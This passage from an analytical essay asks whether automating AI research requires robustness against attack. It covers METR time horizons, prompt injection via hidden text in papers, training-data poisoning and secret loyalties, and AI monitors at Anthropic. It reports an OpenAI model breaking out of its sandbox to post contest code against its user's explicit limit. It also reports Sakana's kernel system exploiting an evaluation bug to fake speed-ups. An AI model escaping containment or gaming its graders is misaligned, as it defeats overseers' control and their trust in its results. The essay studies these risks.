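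That supports the questioner's explanation of the original failure, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and simulated customers are probably easier to resist than a newsroom full of reporters. Success in the simulation also doesn't settle whether AI can run a real business. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reviewed a year in which opinion had swung sharply towards expecting faster progress, and he included AI's continuing struggle to run a business among the evidence against that shift.

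### Pokémon and a robot dog

The sceptic's other example was Pokémon, a children's game in which the player explores a world and uses captured monsters to fight. He said that no language model had finished it with fixed scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its choices. His claim was already slightly out of date, because Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two complete runs of *Pokémon Blue*. The first took 813 hours, and the independent developer who ran it changed the scaffolding along the way. The second used fixed scaffolding and took about half as long.

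Gemini still had a lot of help from its scaffolding, which read information about the map from the game's memory and supplied it as text, so Gemini didn't have to interpret the screen. This fits the questioner's view that poor vision explained much of the trouble. But the scaffolding also let Gemini call on separate copies of itself, with specialised instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Planning a route is part of the skill the sceptic wanted to test, so whoever supplied a method for it did some of the agent's work. Later in 2025, Wyeth, who was very probably the sceptic, still thought the models were weakest at the kind of sequential decisions Pokémon demands. He had come to think the cause might be perception or a lack of training on such tasks.

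The sceptic had also mentioned the absence of robots from the streets, though he called this an unreliable sanity check. In *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark describes an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all by itself, and people working with Claude took 181 minutes to complete them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone did all but one in under ten minutes. It failed to return a ball to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also found hard. Anthropic said it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics and that the gains came from general scaling.

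This is one short set of tasks, reported by the model's developer, and fetching a ball is much easier for a robot than working in a city. Still, the result counts against the idea that each new kind of agency needs its own training. People in the thread who expected quick progress had mostly argued that models did badly at games and shops because nobody had trained them on such things, but this model improved enormously without that training.

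### Eight to sixteen hours of software work

Software was the only area in which the sceptic gave a number, a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic tasks. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and corrected it in March to 11 hours 59 minutes. It later estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current suite has too few tasks of that length. One later estimate also depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

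On these figures, models entered the sceptic's range within about eight months of the exchange and had reached the top of it by May. But the figures are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, so the true value could have been below the sceptic's threshold. A participant in the discussion of *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* dismissed the result as noise from a test suite that the models had nearly exhausted, though not everyone there shared the participant's view that Opus 4.6 was barely better than its predecessor. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of one to four hours, over which models' measured horizons grew during 2025. With 14 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance alone moves the measured rate up or down by about 13 percentage points.

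Longer tasks were also not always harder. In METR's charts, Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Many of the shorter tasks were about cybersecurity. A model can therefore gain a longer horizon by improving at one type of task, without getting better at keeping long projects on course.

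A 50% horizon also describes an agent that fails half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both horizons, in minutes, into the formula gives (27 / 289)^k = 1/4, so k is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model's 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

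The questioner proposed a week of work as the test. If Opus 4.6 has the same k and a horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives it a success rate of about 33% on tasks that take a person 40 hours. This extrapolates beyond the range where METR has good data, and the questioner's standard, that the AI "often" succeeds, is vague. Still, it would be strange to describe a system that succeeds a third of the time as either very bad at agency or a reliable employee.

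The questioner also wanted the work to be messy, with ambiguities that the AI would have to resolve by asking. METR's tasks leave most of this out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are self-contained and well specified to be fair to both the people and the AI agents. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a freelancer or a new employee, rather than for someone who knows the project. An experienced employee might do the same job much faster, in which case a 12-hour horizon would represent considerably less than 12 hours of that employee's time.

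### Large tasks with a clear answer

MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer in length to the proposed test. An AI has to rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code or using the web. It can run the original with different inputs and observe the output, but it has to devise its own structure for the whole program. Clark reports that Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch estimate that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

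AI systems perfectly reproduced 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs in at least one attempt, and the best attempts at another four scored above 99%. Opus 4.7 reproduced a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple. The AI systems struggled most with a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a program for authenticating email. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

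These results pass the questioner's test by length alone. However, the original program takes the place of the client. Checking it gives an immediate and consistent answer to every question about what the new program should do, and nobody has to decide what the program is for. Messy work is hard partly because clients don't know exactly what they want and may change their minds when they see it.

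The original program also gives the agent a dependable way to check its work. If the agent believes it has fixed a bug, it can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. This greatly reduces the need for robust self-verification, since the agent doesn't have to judge its work by reasoning alone. It can still wrongly conclude that the bug is fixed if it tests too few cases.

An easy and reliable check also makes occasional success much more useful. If an agent completes a task half the time, five independent attempts have about a 97% chance of including at least one success, which the check can then pick out. Without the check, the user has no good way to choose between the five results. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for work that is easy to check, while the 80% or 95% horizon is better for work that isn't.

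Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) bases a forecast on this difference. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. But it puts the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. If task length were the main obstacle, a horizon of years in 2026 would suggest a much higher chance.

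*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, gives another reason to be careful with very long horizons. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on everything before it, but they can divide a project that takes several people weeks. An agent might complete such a project by doing many shorter tasks well, in which case a horizon of several weeks would depend more on how well the work divides than on how long the agent can keep working coherently toward one goal. The essay suggests that the idea of a time horizon may start to lose its meaning at that length, and estimates that horizons on extremely well-specified software tasks were already above 100 hours.

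### Capable behaviour with the wrong aim

In 2025 the sceptic argued that if failures of agency were really failures of alignment, models should be doing impressive, agent-like things that nobody wanted, and he saw little of that. He said cheating on coding tasks might be an example, but that the models didn't seem to use sophisticated exploits unless researchers lured them into it.

That has changed. Clark relays OpenAI's account of an unreleased model that the company's staff assigned to a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. They told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest instructions were to submit code on GitHub, a public website. The model found a significant improvement, then spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the outside network, got out and submitted the code.

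This is agency by the definition used here, since the model pursued a goal over many steps and found a way round an obstacle. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the same persistence that makes the model useful on long tasks. The model's weakness was that it gave the contest's rules priority over its user's explicit limit. This mistake resembles the effect of a prompt injection, although nobody planted the rules to mislead the model. The model still did good technical work beforehand.

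### The lost bet

Wyeth made his bet with Daniel Kokotajlo after the publication of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Wyeth first offered to bet $100 that AI agents would not have replaced human AI engineers by 2027. Kokotajlo asked whether they disagreed about anything that would become clear sooner, and they settled on METR's time horizons. Wyeth expected the horizons to level off before they reached 8 hours, and Kokotajlo expected them to keep growing. Kokotajlo said he would expect AGI considerably later if the trend faltered, and Wyeth said he would become very worried that AGI was near if it continued.

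Wyeth reasoned that a task of that length requires an agent to build a detailed understanding of the particular problem, which he thought language models couldn't do. Another participant replied that this might be true only of people, since a model might instead retrieve a solution it had stored from similar problems. The participant added that nobody knew at what task length this would stop working. They expected Wyeth to lose, but still thought that language models were not on the way to AGI.

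Wyeth had also suspected that much of the apparent progress was an illusion caused by training models too closely on benchmarks. He thought METR was competent enough that this would become clear before horizons reached 8 hours. He had named METR as a fair judge in advance, so he could hardly dismiss its figures when they went against him. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5, he wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded after the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he said had still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty.

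By then Wyeth thought very short timelines were more likely than not, although he still gave some weight to much longer ones. He said METR's figure was not the main reason for this view. He was shifting his plans towards research that could produce results sooner and jobs with more influence over the near future.

In late 2025 he had explained some of his mistakes. He had underestimated how far models that reason step by step could improve, and had doubted that the techniques used to predict text would also work for training agents. He thought that optimism had kept him from seeing how good the AI companies were at overcoming obstacles, and that his own field, which includes AIXI, might not help much in predicting progress. He still saw few convincing original ideas from language models, found agents not very useful outside programming, and thought he might be overcorrecting. In his concession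 he maintained that he had been right to predict that developers would find it hard to get models to reason in an internal code instead of words.

The lost bet is directly relevant to his timelines, because they depended on competent agency and he had chosen software horizons as a sign of it. He accepted the result even though METR's tasks are tidier than the "realistic" ones he had mentioned in the exchange about robustness.

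The bet's result is much weaker evidence about whether adversarial robustness is part of agency. METR's tasks contain no attackers, so a model can gain a longer horizon without becoming any harder to manipulate. Opus 4.6's score ended the bet, yet attackers usually hijacked the model within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. If METR's horizon is a fair measure of agency, a system can have a great deal of agency and little resistance to attack. Wyeth could reply that the horizon measures only the part of agency that matters when nobody is trying to manipulate the system, but he would then be giving up the test he had chosen.

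The result is easier to reconcile with his claim that an agent must not fool itself. Long debugging tasks require a model to check its own work, so longer horizons probably reflect some improvement in that ability. It is unclear how much, because the model can learn from a crash or a failed test that something is wrong, even if it would not have noticed by itself.

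## Can AI research be automated by systems that attackers can manipulate?

Attackers can hijack models such as Claude Opus 4.6, but a laboratory that uses one has an advantage over a shop because the laboratory doesn't have to serve the public. It can choose what its research agents read, which programs they install and who can send them messages. When an agent goes wrong, the laboratory can shut it down, restore its files from a backup and repeat the experiment.

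These precautions are the main reason to think that a laboratory could automate AI research with models that can't resist attack. Suppose its agents read n outside documents a day, a fraction q of those documents contain an attack aimed at them, and the model falls for a fraction r of the attacks. Then

expected hijackings per day = n · q · r

Suppose 30,000 agents each read 100 outside documents a day, and one document in 100,000 contains an attack. The agents will meet 30 attacks a day, and if the model falls for 1% of them, an agent will be hijacked about once every three days. Making the model ten times more resistant would reduce this to about once a month, but so would filtering out 90% of the attacks before the agents read them. These numbers are invented, and the factors aren't independent, since attackers will plant more material if it works well. Still, the model's resistance is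 only one of the things a laboratory can change. Anyone who claims that automating AI research requires adversarial robustness has to explain why the other precautions would fail or be too burdensome.

### Main systems and helper systems

FAR AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that train it or check its work. A typical helper is a reward model, which scores the main system's answers during training so that people don't have to score every one.

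The essay treats a helper that can be tricked as a greater danger than a main system that can be tricked. A well-intentioned main system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself until the weakness is gone. But if the main system learns to trick its helper, it receives rewards for the wrong things and may end up capable and badly aligned.

Isolation protects the main system much better than it protects the system's helper. Developers can train the main system on a network with no outside connection, or restrict its use to a short list of people. They can't cut it off from its helper, which has to see the main system's work to judge it. FAR AI suggests limiting what the main system can find out about the helper, and using several helpers that work in different ways. Another suggestion is to return the main system to an earlier version whenever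 the helper has learnt from being fooled, so the helper only has to avoid being fooled the same way twice.

In the online discussion of the essay, a FAR AI researcher imagined people using an isolated system to help build a more robust and better aligned successor. In that case, a manipulable AI would do the research that made later systems hard to manipulate. OpenAI has since done something similar on a small scale by training GPT-6 Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red. People designed that training, but GPT-Red contributed to robustness research and presumably didn't itself need to be hard to fool.

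Another participant doubted that even helpers need general robustness. They argued that a reward model only has to be right about the kinds of things the main system is currently doing, and that if people correct it often enough, poor robustness just means more corrections. The FAR AI researcher partly agreed, but thought the number of corrections might become impractically large, especially when the main system was learning to do things no human could demonstrate. The two disagreed mainly about how much correction would be needed, which probably varies a great deal between tasks.

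The FAR AI essay also gave rough odds on when someone would solve adversarial robustness. It put 20% on a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), 45% on a solution afterwards, and 35% on no solution. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The essay therefore gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive before AI was even that robust. One reason it gave for expecting a later solution was that AI would by then be doing part of the research. These were guesses made in 2023, but they are hard to reconcile with the belief that AI must be robust before it can do AI research.

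The essay concedes to the sceptic that most failures under attack look like incompetence, so their frequency is some reason to expect slower progress. It adds that researchers had known about such failures for about a decade, and that forecasters should already have allowed for them.

### Papers and software

Outsiders could interfere with the AI research assistant in the earlier example as it tests a new training method for arithmetic. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, cites a small study that divided AI research into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Outsiders can most easily interfere with the last of these.

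Anyone who can publish a paper or web page can try to mislead the assistant when it reads about the training method. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, describes a Google DeepMind paper that sorts attacks on AI agents into six types. One type hides commands in parts of a page that people don't see. Another uses emotional or authoritative language to influence the agent's reasoning, and a third uses fabricated statements.

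Scientists have already tried to manipulate AI used to review their work. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported hidden instructions in 17 draft papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, some in white text or tiny type, told any AI reading the paper to review it favourably. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that hidden text did raise the ratings that language models gave. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews could cause 12% of papers to lose their place in the top 30%. Those results come from older models, but authors still have a motive to manipulate AI. An AI research assistant does something close to reviewing when it chooses which papers to build on, and authors want it to choose theirs.

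The laboratory can copy papers into its own library, strip out any text a human reader couldn't see, and block the assistant from sending anything outside. If the assistant then obeys an instruction to upload the laboratory's code, the upload fails. But the library will always be slightly out of date, which matters in a field that changes every month. Filtering also won't remove a normal-looking paper with false results. Human researchers have this problem too, and deal with it by repeating the experiments that matter most to them.

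Next, the assistant needs software, much of which strangers write and give away. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one required by PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for AI research. For about five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious package along with it. Human researchers were installing the software then, and AI research continued despite the attack.

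Language models also introduce a weakness when they write code that relies on packages that don't exist, because an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About 20% of the packages named in the samples didn't exist, with rates of about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

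A laboratory can prevent most of this by letting its agents install packages only from an approved internal collection. Agents then have to wait whenever they need a package that isn't in the collection, because a person or an automated system has to approve it first.

The restriction is most awkward when an agent tries to reproduce other people's results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun everything to confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. In real research, reproducing results this way means running strangers' code. The laboratory can run it on a sealed machine and wipe the machine afterwards, as long as nothing leaves the machine except a result the laboratory can check.

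### Training data

Attackers can also do lasting damage through the data the assistant uses, because a model trained on it keeps what it learns. Some large collections of training images are lists of web addresses. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, whoever buys it next decides what later users of the list will download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two well-known collections for $60.

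An attacker can manipulate a language model by poisoning a very small share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

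Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest model's training set had 260 billion tokens, so they made up about 0.00016% of it. If an attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Going by these results, developers can't protect a model just by adding more clean text.

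Producing gibberish on cue is a simple behaviour, and these models were much smaller than the ones laboratories now use for research, so 250 documents might not be enough to make a leading model falsify experiments. The finding still weakens the idea that larger models are safer because each outsider contributes a smaller share of their training data.

Reversing the conclusion of the arithmetic project is harder than damaging its data. Suppose an attacker changes 2% of the answers in the test set. The model trained with the new method and the one trained without it will both lose about two points, so the difference between them will barely change. To make a useless method look good, the attacker needs errors that favour it, and therefore has to know what the laboratory is comparing. Secrecy makes this harder, and laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their experiments secret.

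The laboratory can avoid outside data for this project because a short program can produce any number of arithmetic problems with correct answers. It can't do the same for a model that has to know about history or medicine. It also can't feasibly check outside data by hand at this scale. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 6,500 years to read 260 billion tokens.

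Developers therefore use AI to filter the data. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models as judges on a massive scale, both for this filtering and to carry out safety training and grade solutions to problems. These judges are helpers in FAR AI's sense. A laboratory that uses them to make up for its main model's weakness needs them to be hard enough to fool.

### Experiments, copies and successors

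Outsiders have little access to the experiments themselves unless they have already got in through the software or the data, though an employee or a hacker could still interfere. Isolation is a relatively minor restriction at this stage, since training a small model on arithmetic doesn't require the internet. The barriers also have to keep models from getting out, as OpenAI learnt when one of its models escaped from its sandbox to enter a public contest.

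Sharing results is riskier, because one misled agent can mislead others. Suppose each misled agent reports to 20 others, each of which has a 10% chance of accepting the bad conclusion. One misled agent then misleads two more on average, those two mislead four, and the error spreads through the laboratory. If the chance is 4%, each misled agent misleads only 0.8 others on average, and the whole chain averages about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. A modest improvement in checking can therefore greatly reduce how far an error spreads. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had influenced one another.

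A laboratory can limit the spread of manipulation by having agents exchange measurements instead of persuasive prose, or by keeping groups of agents apart. Both measures waste effort, because measurements often leave out why an experiment failed, and separate groups will repeat one another's mistakes and discoveries.

Manipulation is most serious when an AI system trains its successor. Some researchers worry that an attacker, such as a foreign state, an employee or another AI system, could poison a model's training to give it a secret loyalty to the attacker. If that model later does most of the laboratory's research, it could pass the loyalty on to every model that follows. The danger becomes much greater once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because people will then be less involved in building each new model.

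Proposed defences include a tamper-proof record of all training data, controls that stop anyone from swapping one model for another, and audits of each finished model. Security measures that only keep outsiders out won't stop an employee. Restoring a backup works only if somebody notices the problem and knows which backup is clean, so the argument from repair is weakest here.

Even so, a secret loyalty would not necessarily stop a laboratory from automating its research. The corrupted system might be an excellent researcher, just as Mele's brainwashed philosopher still does good philosophy. The laboratory would then have automated AI research for somebody else's benefit. That would be a disaster and a strong reason to want robustness, but it would not support the requirement claim, which is that AI research can't be automated at all without robustness.

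Attacks that spoil research support more directly the claim that automating research requires adversarial robustness. If poisoned data or false papers made enough of the results wrong, the laboratory would stop making progress. But while an attacker who wants to steal code or plant a loyalty needs to succeed only once, this attacker would have to spoil results repeatedly, in many projects, without being noticed, even as the laboratory kept testing whether its new models worked.

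### How much research these models already do

AI companies already do a lot of their research with models that attackers can sometimes hijack. Anthropic measures its use of AI by rating research tasks from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

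In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D by this measure, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require the AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

The index depends heavily on Claude's own judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how AI was contributing to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the rating. If that model too readily rates AI as leading rather than collaborating, 26% is too high. But a constant bias couldn't easily explain the rise from under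 1% in six months, because it would have inflated the February figure too.

Claude's share grew over roughly the same months in which Anthropic's models became much harder to hijack. Greater general ability is a simpler explanation for this growth than greater robustness, because agents working on a company's internal platform should rarely encounter material from attackers. But a defender of the requirement claim could say that robustness made the growth possible, and the index can't rule this out.

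OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The system does real work, but OpenAI's figures describe what people and AI did together.

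The pace of progress is a better test of whether all this work is useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of that pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

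Earlier published estimates were lower. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times only six weeks before. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the new report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

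METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. On a simple reading, the estimate implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR also warned that its measure may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

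Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

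Employees' own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and estimated their own gains, not the whole company's. The gap between 12 and 2 also suggests that something other than the speed of individual tasks now limits the company's progress.

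These findings show that partial automation can matter a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had objected that Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. If METR's later estimate is right, Anthropic has since had such an acceleration, with models that attackers can still sometimes manipulate.

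### What people still contribute

People remain involved in nearly all of this work, so it is weaker evidence that research doesn't need robust AI. The human supervisors may supply the robustness the models lack. At AL4, by definition, a person supervises everything Claude leads. METR also found that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. In McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

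Supervising AI takes up a lot of people's time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic study in which the company's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian article on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in such sessions could take more than half the working week.

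The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose human checking takes a fifth of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project could be at most five times faster. A laboratory can therefore double its pace and keep its human checks, but to go more than five times faster it has to spend less time on them.

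Human supervisors may not be doing much to stop attackers. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about 21,000 of roughly a billion that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 went to people.

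These monitors look for dangerous behaviour in general, so the figures don't show how many attacks there were or how many the monitors missed. They do show that AI systems do nearly all of the routine monitoring, while people set the rules, investigate the worst cases and decide what the agents can access. Access restrictions and AI helpers seem to make up for the agents' lack of resistance to attack at least as much as human reviewers do, which supports the separability argument more than the 26% figure alone does. Relying on AI helpers also makes FAR AI's concern that they can be exploited more pressing, because people may never see an attack that fools both an agent and its monitor.

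People are still useful as a second check, even when they are easy to fool, because their weaknesses differ from a model's. An AI may follow instructions hidden in white text on a white page, which a person reading the page wouldn't see. A person might approve a faulty program that an AI would reject after running it.

Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI does more of the research, because fewer results will be easy for people to understand, people will have less time to examine them, and competition will push companies to move quickly. Lermen (2026) cites two near-term forecasts of full automation. OpenAI's chief scientist predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI R&D will need no human involvement by the end of that year. Lermen cautions that statements from commercial laboratories need to be read in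 context.

The requirement claim is therefore probably false for research that AI does under human supervision in a laboratory with controlled access. Such work is already a large part of AI research at Anthropic, and the models involved can't resist every attack. No laboratory has fully automated AI research, so there is no direct evidence about that case. A fully automated laboratory could still limit its contact with outsiders and use AI monitors, but the monitors would need to withstand attacks that might currently reach a person.

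A closed laboratory would have more trouble replacing the people who judge its results. Restricting what agents read does not stop them from believing their own lucky measurements or flawed proofs. The laboratory may even be worse at catching such mistakes, because the restrictions that protect it from attackers also exclude rival researchers who would have noticed them.

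## Can an AI researcher avoid being fooled by its own results?

A laboratory that keeps attackers away from its research agents still has to deal with the agents' own wrong results. The questioner suggested "robust self-verification is required" as a clearer way to put the sceptic's point. This is the strongest form of the claim that robustness is required, because it applies even to a laboratory with no outside connections.

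A laboratory that can't tell useful methods from useless ones won't improve its models, so it needs reliable checking. The AI itself may not have to be good at checking, since tests, proof checkers and people might do it instead.

### How a false success survives

Much automated research runs as a loop. An AI proposes a change, such as a new training method or a faster program, and tests it. A grader scores the result, and the system keeps the change if the score goes up. Later proposals build on the changes it has kept.

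The loop quickly discards mistakes that lower the score but keeps those that raise it, and the AI may copy them into later proposals. A mistake can raise the score through luck, as when the best of 200 useless variants appears to help, or through a flaw in the grader. Running the test again usually exposes luck, but a flawed grader gives the same high score every time.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes this as a central failure of such loops. The study covers thousands of runs by agents built on three leading models, and compares how the agents performed on tasks they could see with how they performed on tasks held back from them.

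### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese company Sakana AI ran into this problem publicly. In February 2025 it announced a system that automatically writes CUDA kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an Nvidia graphics chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so writing them is part of AI R&D.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models translated an operation into a kernel and a program compared the kernel's output with the original's. The models then generated new versions, four at a time. The system discarded those that gave wrong answers and timed the rest. Before the next round, it gave the models up to five correct kernels, arranged from slowest to fastest, so that they could infer what made a kernel fast. It also archived successful kernels as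 examples for other operations.

Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as the originals for 186 of 250 operations, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. It claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that, within days, a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana apologised and said, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

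*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revised version of the benchmark Sakana had used, describes a trick of this kind. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads its answer from memory that still holds the correct result of an earlier calculation, so the kernel looks both accurate and extremely fast. Other kernels did some work but relied on peculiarities of the test. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), such kernels passed on the benchmark's inputs but silently failed on other inputs of the same declared type.

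The loop's design could make this worse. A kernel that bypassed the correctness check would appear at the end of the list as the fastest, making it the most attractive example to imitate.

Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of the exploits in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with loopholes. Some fake kernels had shown speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, so a few could distort the average. For example, if 97% of tasks had a speed-up of 1.49 times and the other 3% had a fake speed-up of 56 times, the average would be about 3.13 times. The median that Sakana first reported is much less sensitive to a few such fakes.

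The researchers also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs and starting conditions. Their system still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on it, so the loop could find real improvements with a better grader. An outside team also recovered legitimate results from Sakana's original archive in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). For each of 59 problems, they took the fastest supposedly correct kernel, reviewed it for cheating, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

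In this case, people supplied the verification that the automated system lacked. An outsider read the code, and engineers then repaired the tests. The Stanford lab also published guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible, given the limit on how fast a chip can calculate.

Sakana's later system added language models as reviewers. They correctly judged whether a kernel had compilation errors 82% of the time, memory access errors 80% of the time and numerical errors 73% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50% on these sets of 30 kernels. Reviewers this accurate can save time by filtering out bad candidates, but a laboratory couldn't safely let them make the final decision.

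### Cheating and being fooled

It is unclear whether the models in Sakana's system could tell that their kernels were fake. If they could, they were able to verify their own work and cheated knowingly.

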